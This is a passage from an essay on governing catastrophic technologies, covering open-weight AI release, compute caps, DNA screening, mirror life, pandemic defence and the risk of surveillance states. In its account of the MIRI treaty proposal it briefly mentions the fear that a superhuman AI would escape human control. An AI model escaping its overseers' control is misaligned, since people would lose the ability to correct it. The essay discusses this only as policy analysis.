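In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that if governments leave AI companies largely alone, somebody will release highly capable models openly, which would drastically increase the risk from malicious people. They doubt that defences could keep up, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against. They favour an international halt to the most advanced AI development, though misuse by individuals is only one of their reasons. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction.

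Developers can reduce the danger of an open-weight model before they release it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed material about dangerous biology. The models resisted a good deal of later training on the removed material, and filtering had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use such information if a user included it in the prompt. Filtering may therefore help more against beginners who do not know what to look for than against people who already have the right documents. It also seems less suited to cyber capabilities, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs is also needed to write good software.

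An attacker who gets advice from a model on making a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Suppose that the restrictions on a closed model would stop half of such attackers, and that DNA screening would independently stop 56 per cent, as in the earlier example with 80 per cent coverage. Together they would stop 78 per cent. After an open-weight release, only screening would remain, and it would stop 56 per cent. A cyberattack needs no delivery of physical material, so there may be no second point at which to stop it.

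### Strong control of firms, weak control of individuals

Licensing accepts the weak-control assumption about individuals but depends on nearly the opposite assumption about companies. The state has to be able to find every important supplier, inspect it, and punish it if it breaks the rules. This is often realistic because a company has an address, bank accounts and employees who may report it. It also usually wants to stay in business, so fines and the loss of a licence can deter it in a way that no punishment can deter a person who expects to die.

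Governments can still fail to control companies. Firms may influence the rules in their own favour, and Hopkins lists this "regulatory capture" among the main problems for DNA screening. An underfunded regulator may approve software it has not properly tested. But these are ordinary failures of government, and a country can work on them without making anyone wear a surveillance camera.

Control points also change which countries matter most. A country with a weak police force endangers everyone when prevention depends on watching individuals, but it matters much less when prevention depends on watching suppliers, provided that it has no suppliers of its own and foreign companies check the orders they receive from it. The United States, China and the EU together have about 70 per cent of the providers of gene-length DNA. China alone has a third of them, and its government is already good at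 controlling companies, so its cooperation could help more than better policing in dozens of fragile states. However, about 60 providers are based elsewhere, and an attacker needs only one that will sell to him.

This advantage lasts only while the attacker needs the supplier. Controls on nuclear material have lasted because it has stayed difficult to make for 80 years. DNA synthesis is moving from a few hundred companies towards machines that a laboratory can own, and AI capabilities spread from a developer's computers to anyone's within months. Once that happens, the state can still regulate the company that makes the next machine or model, but it has to find a person to stop them from misusing one that already exists, so a country with a weak police force again becomes a danger to everyone.

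## Restricting a technology early or building defences against it

If states cannot control individuals who hold a dangerous capability, they can still try to prevent such capabilities from being developed or spreading, or to reduce the harm when someone uses them. Neither approach depends on finding the attacker in time, but each requires other things of the state.

### Giving up some inventions

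Bostrom dismisses general relinquishment, the idea of stopping technological development altogether. He thinks it is unrealistic because people everywhere would have to stop inventing almost completely. If they did, he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

He is much more in favour of giving up particular lines of research. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might use less energy and a smaller plant than existing methods. A smaller plant is easier to hide, and Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a company to build a laser enrichment plant, although physicists had asked it to assess the proliferation risk first. The company never built that plant, but development of the method has continued.

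Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because the order matters. Suppose that a weapon arrives in 2040 and a defence against it in 2050, and that 0.08 attacks a year succeed until then, as in the earlier example where police stop 99 per cent of attempts. The chance of no successful attack in those ten years is about 45 per cent. Delaying the weapon by four years and bringing the defence forward by four would cut the gap to two years and raise the chance to about 85 per cent. A ban that delayed both by four years would leave the gap at ten. Restricting a whole field can therefore achieve little if the same field has to produce the defence, although Bostrom notes that a delay could still help if civilization is getting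 better at handling such dangers.

The rule is hard to apply. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but by the time they understand its effects, it is hard to change. Many technologies, such as DNA synthesis, are also both dangerous and protective. And if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence, changing the order of invention only delays the danger.

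Following it also earns little money. Nielsen observes that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, because a company that makes everyone safer can charge only its own customers. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Such a tax is easier to set for harm that has already happened than for a catastrophe that may never happen.

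### Warnings that spread the danger

A state that wants to stop a line of research usually has to explain why. In the "easy nukes" story, Szilard's warnings spread the dangerous idea, and physicists work out the secret from the ban itself. Secrecy had a similar effect in reality. In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists then began to withhold their results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Spies had helped, but Bostrom says the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

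A hint about a dangerous technology can be enough for someone to work out how to make it. Ted Taylor mentioned in an interview that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design after reading the interview. Nielsen also thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several people who were drawn to power to start what became the leading AI companies.

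Even doubts about a warning can do harm, because they may prompt scientists to test it. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) consider what would happen if somebody publicly described a design for a virus that spreads unnoticed and kills years later. They expect that well-meaning scientists would run experiments to find out whether it could work. If it could, publishing the evidence would put the virus within reach of people with far less skill.

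### The unilateralist's curse

A secret is especially hard to keep when any one of many people can reveal it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action alone, relying on their own judgement. The action will be taken more often than it should be, because only one member has to be too optimistic about it.

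Suppose publishing a discovery would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each scientist who knows about it estimates the value separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Each scientist then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly publishing.

| Scientists who know | Chance that at least one publishes |
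|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The scientists could avoid most of these mistakes by deferring to the group, as the "principle of conformity" recommends. If five of them held a vote and kept to the result, the chance of publication would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent. They could also be more cautious individually. If each of ten scientists published only when the estimate was above about 1.1, the group would be no more likely to publish than a single scientist acting alone. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* similarly argues that people wrongly think of the curse as a flaw affecting all agents as such. But the correction works only if nearly all the scientists make it, and one who has never heard of the problem can still publish.

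*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, and quotes Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conceding this. A scientist who publishes a useful result against the advice of colleagues is also acting unilaterally, which is a good reason not to apply the principle to research in general. The objection is weaker where publishing could be catastrophic, because a scientist who withholds a result can still publish it later but cannot take it back once it is published.

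The unilateralist's curse extends the weak-control problem to people who mean no harm. None of these scientists belongs to the apocalyptic residual, so a police force that stopped every malicious person would still leave the scientists free to release the recipe.

### Mirror life

The debate over mirror life is a current test of early restriction. Every known organism builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade much of the immune defence of humans, animals and plants, because immune systems recognize molecules by their shape. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. The group, which included researchers who had hoped to make mirror cells, recommended that nobody create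 one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that making one was at least ten years away and would take large investments, so they could alert the public without giving anyone a usable weapon. Society would also lose little by not making one, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without a living mirror cell.

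Researchers disagree more about where the work should stop. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Some chemists worry that a broad ban would block medicines because of an organism that may never exist. A narrow ban would protect their work but leave fewer steps between legal research and the first mirror cell.

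For now, the restriction requires almost no control over individuals. Ready-made mirror parts do not exist in nature, so a team would need money, specialist suppliers and years of work. Funders, universities and governments can influence such teams, but they cannot rely on the teams' goodwill alone. If 30 laboratories could make a mirror cell, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, the chance that none did within ten years would be only about 5 per cent.

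After the first success, control would become much harder. A bacterium copies itself, so anyone with a living sample and suitable nutrients could grow more. The state would then have to stop individuals from doing something cheap and easy to hide. Restriction has to come early because a state that could control the laboratories might be unable to control everyone afterwards.

### Mapping inventions before they exist

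The warning about mirror life also supports part of Ćirković's objection that the semi-anarchic default condition concerns only what happens after an invention. He wants governance to start earlier, by studying which inventions are within reach. He proposes a map showing which possible discoveries lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He compares its users to a good mechanic, who does not remember every part of a car but knows how the main groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail. Researchers could build the map from expert surveys, patent records and computer models. They could also draw on "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build.

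The obvious objection is that there are too many possible technologies to map. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. He admits that this does not show the problem is solvable, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems too generous to his proposal, since a government that relied on the map would need some reason to think it complete. An incomplete map could still be useful. The scientists who warned about mirror life studied a single branch and found a danger years before anybody could create it.

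A map would also have the same problem as Szilard's warnings, because the better it showed where the dangerous technologies were, the more it would help somebody looking for one. A government could keep the most dangerous parts secret, but many researchers would have to contribute to those parts, and any one researcher could publish them.

### Caps on AI training

Several proposals would restrict AI by limiting the computing power that developers may use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed that hardware report its use to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

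Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went into more detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their main fear is that an AI far more capable than people would escape human control. Misuse by individuals is a secondary reason for their plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

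| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The H100 was a leading AI chip when the first of these proposals appeared. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company or a rich individual could afford. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 would take about four years to reach the banned level. The limit on private holdings is meant to leave small users alone while making large secret projects difficult.

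Inspectors would have to find nearly all the large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the supply chain, watching for unusual electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers, among other methods. They stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total, so a tiny accounting error can matter, as it can with plutonium. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of them, 10,000 would be missing. Working together, those chips could reach the banned level in a little over two days and a hundred times that level in about eight months.

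The plan would also become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, one chip could do what had previously taken 16. Enforcement would eventually have to extend from companies to people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

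Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and that governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This is control over individuals, but only over a small group that states could identify. It would still have to be very reliable, because if one researcher published a major advance, everyone would have it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind current language models), cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2.

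The cap also does nothing about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues say that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would be more invasive. Copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would stay on people's computers. Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, each took at least four times as much computing power to train as the cap would allow.

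A pause joined by only some countries would gain limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They want restrictions that could last for decades, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

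### Defensive acceleration and adaptation

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as secure software, disease detection and local energy supplies. He called this alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. These technologies can make people safer without a central authority that decides who is dangerous, so he sees them as protection against powerful governments as well as criminals.

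Buterin's proposal overlaps with differential technological development but puts more emphasis on building defences than on restricting dangerous technologies. It also gives markets a larger role, though Nielsen thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make protecting everyone as profitable as taking risks.

Jamie Bernardi and co-authors apply a related idea to AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controls on developers become less feasible as training gets cheaper and more people can build a given capability, so society should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. Preparations can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from causing harm, or repair the damage. For a hospital facing AI-assisted cyberattacks, these might be tougher enforcement against criminal groups, better-protected software, and backups that let doctors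 keep working.

How much this achieves depends on whether the defences can be ready in time. A hospital might install a software update in the few months that open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed models. A country could not rebuild its ventilation systems that quickly, so work on slow defences like these has to begin before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

### How to survive an engineered pandemic

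Pandemic defence shows what such preparation might involve. Gopal and colleagues, who work on this kind of defence, think vaccines would be too slow against the worst pathogens. The Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its identification, while the American government's ambitious target for a new vaccine was 130 days. An attacker could also release several viruses in several airports at once.

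They describe two ways in which a pandemic could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a disease is so contagious and deadly that the people who supply food, water, power and policing die or refuse to work. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus causes few symptoms at first, infects most of humanity, and kills years later. The defences they propose fall into three main groups.

Detection matters most against a Stealth virus. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and airports, and look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. Since every pandemic must grow, this could catch a pathogen nobody had seen before. If infections doubled every week, finding the virus ten weeks earlier would mean that about a thousandth as many people had caught it.

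Protective equipment keeps essential workers alive and willing to work. N95 masks are not good enough, since even correctly worn ones blocked only 79 to 90 per cent of coronavirus particles in tests. Gopal and colleagues want comfortable devices that blow clean air around the face and remove at least 99.97 per cent of infectious particles, for about $200 each, or $2 billion for ten million workers. If there were not enough devices, doctors and nurses would get them after workers in food, water, power and policing, because society can survive longer without hospitals than without food.

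Cleaning the air with better ventilation and ultraviolet light would protect even people who wear no protective equipment. Lamps that emit light at 222 nanometres can disable 90 per cent of airborne viruses within a minute at levels that North American workplace guidance treated as safe in 2023. Gopal and colleagues wanted more research on whether stronger light is safe and how well the lamps work in everyday use. Employers might pay for some of these measures, because infectious diseases cost American businesses an estimated $300 billion a year in lost productivity. That would partly solve the problem of funding a public good.

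These defences don't have to be nearly perfect to work. Gopal and colleagues assume that, without precautions, someone infected with a Wildfire disease would pass it to more than 5.5 others on average. If the number were exactly 5.5, blocking about 82 per cent of transmission would be enough to make the outbreak shrink. By contrast, in the earlier example where one success was catastrophic, states had to stop 99.987 per cent of attacks.

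Several partial defences can together prevent 82 per cent of infections. Suppose that 60 per cent of infections happened in public buildings and that lamps and ventilation prevented 90 per cent of those. Each case would still infect about 2.5 others. If protective equipment and staying at home prevented 65 per cent of the remaining infections, that number would fall to about 0.9 and the outbreak would die out. Many people could still die before it ended. If 5 per cent of humanity caught a disease that killed a fifth of those infected, about 80 million people would die, which is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

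These defences can work without the state finding the attacker, and they would also help against a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. But they require a competent state, with up-to-date lists of essential workers, stockpiles close to where those workers live, and factories that can keep making equipment if trade stops. People also have to believe the state's warnings. Gopal and colleagues expect this to be especially hard with a Stealth virus, because politicians would have to impose costly measures while nobody was visibly ill.

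### Whether defence can work everywhere

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They expect AI to help create at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against, possibly biological weapons. Even where defence eventually works, attacks may come before the defences are ready. AI might one day secure all critical software, but there would probably be a period before then when it could attack systems that nobody had yet secured.

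In their earlier paper, Barnett and Scher add that defensive acceleration has to succeed in every relevant field, because threats of retaliation do not deter someone who is willing to die. If there were ten fields, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of having an adequate defence, the chance that all ten would have one is about 35 per cent. An attacker could also look for the field with the weakest defence.

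One reply is that restriction has a similar weakness, since a ban has to hold in every capable country and laboratory for as long as the danger lasts. Another is that defence against biological threats may be more feasible than the MIRI researchers suggest. Developing a cure for every possible virus is hard, but filters and ultraviolet light can work against a virus that nobody has identified. Barnett and Scher themselves accept that defensive acceleration could avoid some risks, and say that strong controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would make it more viable. DNA screening is one such control.

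Mirror life, however, supports their doubt. Respirators and clean indoor air might protect people from a mirror bacterium, but not crops, forests or wild animals. Defences that work against a virus passed between people could therefore fail against an organism that spreads through soil and water.

Buterin also sees a possible role for restriction alongside defence. In January 2025 he suggested that, if stronger measures became necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. This would resemble the MIRI plan but be much shorter.

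### What each approach needs, and how it fails

| | Early restriction | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the state has to control | Laboratories, chip owners and some researchers | Hardly anyone, though it needs public cooperation |
| Other countries | Nearly every capable country has to take part | A country can protect itself to some extent |
| When it has to be ready | Before the invention | Before the first serious attack |
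| Main cost | Lost benefits and inspections | Equipment, buildings and stockpiles |
| If it half works | The danger arrives later | Each attack does less harm |

Restriction can fail suddenly. Once one laboratory makes the organism or one researcher publishes the algorithm, every state has to police individuals again. The ban may also have left the world less prepared, because people who are forbidden to make a mirror bacterium cannot fully test a defence against one. If only law-abiding groups stopped their work, a secret programme might be the first to succeed.

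Defence more often fails only in part. Some buildings have no lamps, some workers do not get a respirator and some people refuse to wear one, but those who are protected still benefit. A government can learn from a small outbreak and fix the gaps before a larger one. This advantage disappears if the first attack is much worse than the defences were built for or comes in a field nobody prepared for.

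The value of a delay depends on whether defences against the danger can be built in that time. Ten years without an engineered pandemic could be enough to stockpile respirators and equip many public buildings to clean their air, after which the restriction would matter less. Nobody yet knows how to protect crops and wild animals from mirror life, so a restriction on it might have to last indefinitely.

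## The risks of a state strong enough to stop everyone

A government able to stop everyone who might destroy civilization could use the same power against its opponents. Cleaning indoor air gives a ruler no extra power, but requiring everyone to wear a camera gives him a great deal. The central objection to ending weak control is that doing so could itself cause a catastrophe, since governments have carried out far more mass killing than terrorists have.

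### How many people governments have killed

The political scientist R. J. Rummel called the murder of people by governments "democide". In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that it killed about 169 million people in the twentieth century. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, he later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million, about six times the number who died in combat.

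A third of the higher figure comes from two revisions. Rummel added 38 million deaths for the Chinese famine of 1958–62, which he had previously left out, and 50 million for colonial rule. Anyone who regards the famine as the result of disastrous policy rather than murder can subtract all 38 million. His figure of 61.9 million for the Soviet Union is also much higher than later estimates. The historian Timothy Snyder, using archives that opened after 1991, estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. Rummel covered a longer period, but that explains only part of the gap. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff, who criticized the book in a 1996 review but later answered some of its other critics, points out that democide is a broader category than genocide.

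Even 100 million deaths would far exceed the toll from terrorism. The Global Terrorism Database records somewhat under half a million deaths between 1970 and 2020. Ordinary murderers kill many more people than terrorists do. At the 2021 rate of 458,000 a year, they would kill about 46 million in a century, less than half that low figure for governments. The line between states and other killers is sometimes unclear. The Taiping Rebellion, which a failed examination candidate started in China in 1850, led to perhaps 20 million deaths, but by then the rebels had an army and a capital city.

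No government has reached Bostrom's threshold for devastation either, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The Chinese famine killed a little over 1 per cent. States have proved willing and able to kill tens of millions of people, which no individual has yet been able to do, but this record does not show how likely a state is to kill a billion. These governments killed on this scale without anything like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, although better surveillance would have made it harder for their victims to hide or resist.

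### Totalitarianism that never ends

A regime could ruin humanity's future without killing most people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose its chance of anything better. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how this might happen.

Totalitarian governments have mostly been short-lived. Hitler's lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. Stalin and Mao died in power, but their successors relaxed the system. In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan attributes this to a dilemma over succession. A regime needs new leaders who believe in it. But a regime with free and prosperous rivals must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their belief. A world government would have no rivals to fall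 behind, so it could isolate its future leaders without that risk. Caplan therefore fears any move towards world government, and any technology that helps a regime solve the problem of succession, such as a drug that kept a dictator alive for centuries.

North Korea partly fits his account. Three generations of one family have ruled it since 1948 by keeping most of its people away from outside influences, even though it borders a free and much richer country. This isolation has made it very poor, and it survives partly with Chinese help. A totalitarian world government would have no rival states to fall behind.

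The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government by moving abroad. Emigration saves some of a regime's victims, and the threat of it gives governments a reason to treat people better.

Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. If the risk is constant, that is about 0.5 per cent per century. He called the estimate guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over the danger. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also treats it as fairly unlikely, because a regime would have to gain control of much of the world and then entrench itself. But a worldwide surveillance system under a single authority would make it much easier to gain that control,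 and a regime that captured the system would have the tools to entrench itself. An estimate for today's divided world could therefore be much too low for a world with such a system.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, usually argues for much smaller government. He describes this as the one important argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer, and he admits that he chose the title to attract readers. He is defending an intrusive state, and does not want it to ban criticism or send anyone to a concentration camp. His argument has five steps:

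1. Human survival matters enormously. If 8 billion people live at a time, for 80 years each, a million more years would contain 100 trillion lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of 100 million lives.
2. Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can nearly always misuse it.
3. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.
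4. Among 8 billion people, somebody will want to.
5. Restricting particular technologies will fail because nobody can foresee them all, and defence will fail because destruction is easier than protection. That leaves close monitoring of everyone, including officials.

The fourth step is hard to deny if everyone has the means. Even if only one person in a billion were willing to use them, there would be eight such people on average, and only a 0.03 per cent chance that there would be none.

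The third step is much weaker. Huemer infers it from trends in what technology can do, but whether one person can destroy everything also depends on who can get the technology and what protects everyone else. The jet airliner, his own example, became more powerful and made travel cheaper, but an ordinary person still cannot buy one. After hijackers used airliners as weapons in 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors. Technology could keep getting more powerful and cheaper for a long time without enabling one person to cause extinction.

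Huemer supports the fifth step with the story of the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, who told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles, because missiles were cheaper. The story shows that a superpower can overwhelm a defence by building more weapons, but a lone attacker cannot respond to better air filters by building a thousand more laboratories. Air filters can also work against a virus that nobody foresaw, which weakens Huemer's claim that defenders must anticipate each threat.

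Monitoring might also fail in the world Huemer describes, especially if one takes his third step literally, because a plot that takes only an afternoon gives the police almost no time to act.

His fourth step also applies to the state's own staff. The worldwide system described earlier would need about 17 million people to review alarms. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, about 17 of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual, and they would know how the system worked. Huemer says officials need watching most of all, but he does not say who would watch the people at the top.

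The first step supports both sides equally. If a permanent tyranny made future lives worthless, a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of one would also mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. So the size of the future is a reason to take both dangers seriously, but the choice between them still depends on how likely each one is.

### Is the danger from individuals growing?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post named after Bostrom's idea, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts the trend that Huemer extrapolates. Hanson had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs or computers are letting small groups do ever more damage, as many people say. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago.

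Kelly's claim is too strong. The Germanwings co-pilot killed 150 people in a moment, which few people in the ancient world could have done alone, except perhaps by setting fire to a crowded building. Hanson also quotes more careful evidence from Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how many people a weapon could kill in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

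These observations count against a steady increase but are weak evidence against a sudden one. For example, no one could have predicted the destruction of Hiroshima from a 1944 chart of the deadliest bombs.

Hanson also fears that unlikely disasters may make bad policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. It is very difficult to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. He thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the response to early fears about nanotechnology. He wants governments to get better at governing, so that people can have more of the benefits of government with fewer of its harms, and doesn't conclude that governments should do nothing.

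### Tabarrok's defence of open societies

Maxwell Tabarrok attacks Bostrom's view more directly in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He misreads Bostrom in places, but his main arguments do not depend on the misreading. He argues that a free society discovers defences as well as dangers, so faster progress can make people safer.

He uses Bostrom's urn to explain why. Suppose that every black ball has an antidote in the urn, and that a civilization survives if it draws the antidote before the black ball or at the same time. Drawing several balls at once makes it more likely that a black ball and its antidote will come out together, but the effect is small unless people draw a huge number at once. With 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote, the chance of survival is 50 per cent if people draw one ball at a time, about 55 per cent if they draw ten at a time, and 75 per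 cent if they draw fifty at a time.

Speeding up research might help more. In the earlier example of a defence that arrives ten years after the weapon, the chance of no successful attack in between was about 45 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to five years and the chance would rise to about 67 per cent. But this assumes that attackers don't speed up as well, and that countries install defences as quickly as researchers invent them. A laboratory can design a respirator in a month, but equipping a whole country takes far longer.

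Tabarrok also argues that a world surveillance state would increase the danger. To prevent catastrophes for centuries, it would have to stay in power for centuries, which would give it reason to crush dissent and hold back any industry that might produce a rival elite. It would also search for black balls, because it would want the most destructive weapons for itself. And a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many governments could tax carbon emissions but subsidize fossil fuels instead.

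These are good reasons to fear a world state, but much weaker reasons to oppose DNA screening or inspections of nuclear plants. Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of a few dangerous technologies might bring some easy gains.

### Whether Bostrom plays down the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized Bostrom's paper in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of how researchers study existential risk. They presented his paper as an argument for extreme surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state might take over. They found little evidence that such policies were needed or would work.

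Bostrom's defenders replied that this leaves out his qualifications, including his list of ways surveillance could go wrong. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and people who felt they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

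Bostrom's defenders are right about what he wrote, but his critics have a better case about emphasis. His paper appeared in a policy journal and begins with a box of policy implications, one of which mentions "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". By his own account, the paper contains "almost nothing about the potential downsides", because he thought people already knew them well. An official who read only the box would learn the purpose of the surveillance but not how a ruler might abuse it.

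Bostrom also concedes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He does not recommend this, but it shows that the hypothesis is about preventing devastation, and that any requirement of legitimacy has to be justified separately.

### A system waiting for its key

Bostrom adopts the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system intended for limited use that later rulers could use without those limits. He quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a frightened or malicious government could later use them against everyone.

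Before the Second World War, the Dutch government kept an unusually complete population register, which included each person's religion. After the German invasion in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews, which the officials who built it had not intended. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians also point to other causes of this difference, including the type of German administration and the lack of places to hide.

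A small risk from each government adds up. Suppose a new government takes office every five years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the state's powers of control. Over a century, the chance that at least one would be willing is about 18 per cent.

Bostrom has two answers. The first is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. Suppose a calm project carries a 4 per cent risk of tyranny, and without it there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis project that carries a 20 per cent risk. Waiting would then carry a 6 per cent risk, so the calm project would be safer. But if the calm project prevented the crisis project only half the time, the total risk would be about 7 per cent, and waiting would be safer. After an attack, a frightened government might well expand the existing system.

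Bostrom's second answer is that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection against devastation. That is true in principle, but how much risk is worth accepting depends on how much protection the system gives. He also notes that leaders with better surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions, and that stronger control at home has sometimes made wars between states worse.

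### Splitting the key

Structured transparency makes a system less useful to a tyrant by letting each party learn only what it needs and preventing any single party from operating the system alone. For example, a police officer might learn that somebody has bought a dangerous combination of chemicals without seeing what anyone else has bought. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out the idea in 2020. They distinguish between keeping the original data private, limiting what people can work out from the results, checking that the data and results are genuine, and deciding who can change the rules.

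Cryptography can enforce part of this. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five pieces unlock the data but two reveal nothing. Suppose a court, the police, a privacy regulator, the parliamentary opposition and a foreign partner hold one piece each. Suppose also that each holder, independently of the others, has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the system and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing in a real emergency.

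| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough are willing to abuse it | Chance that a real emergency is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Practically zero |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three holders cuts the chance of abuse from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent. But in the earlier example where one success was catastrophic, states could miss only about 0.013 per cent of attempts, and the delays from requiring three holders would alone cause nine times that many misses. Requiring two would be reliable enough, but the chance of abuse would rise to 8 per cent. For a slower or less destructive weapon, three holders might be a good compromise.

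The calculation also assumes that the holders are independent, which is the hardest condition to guarantee. If there were a 2 per cent chance that one party or one coup would capture all five, the chance of abuse could never fall below 2 per cent, however many had to agree. Bostrom mentions in a note that the leaders of the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

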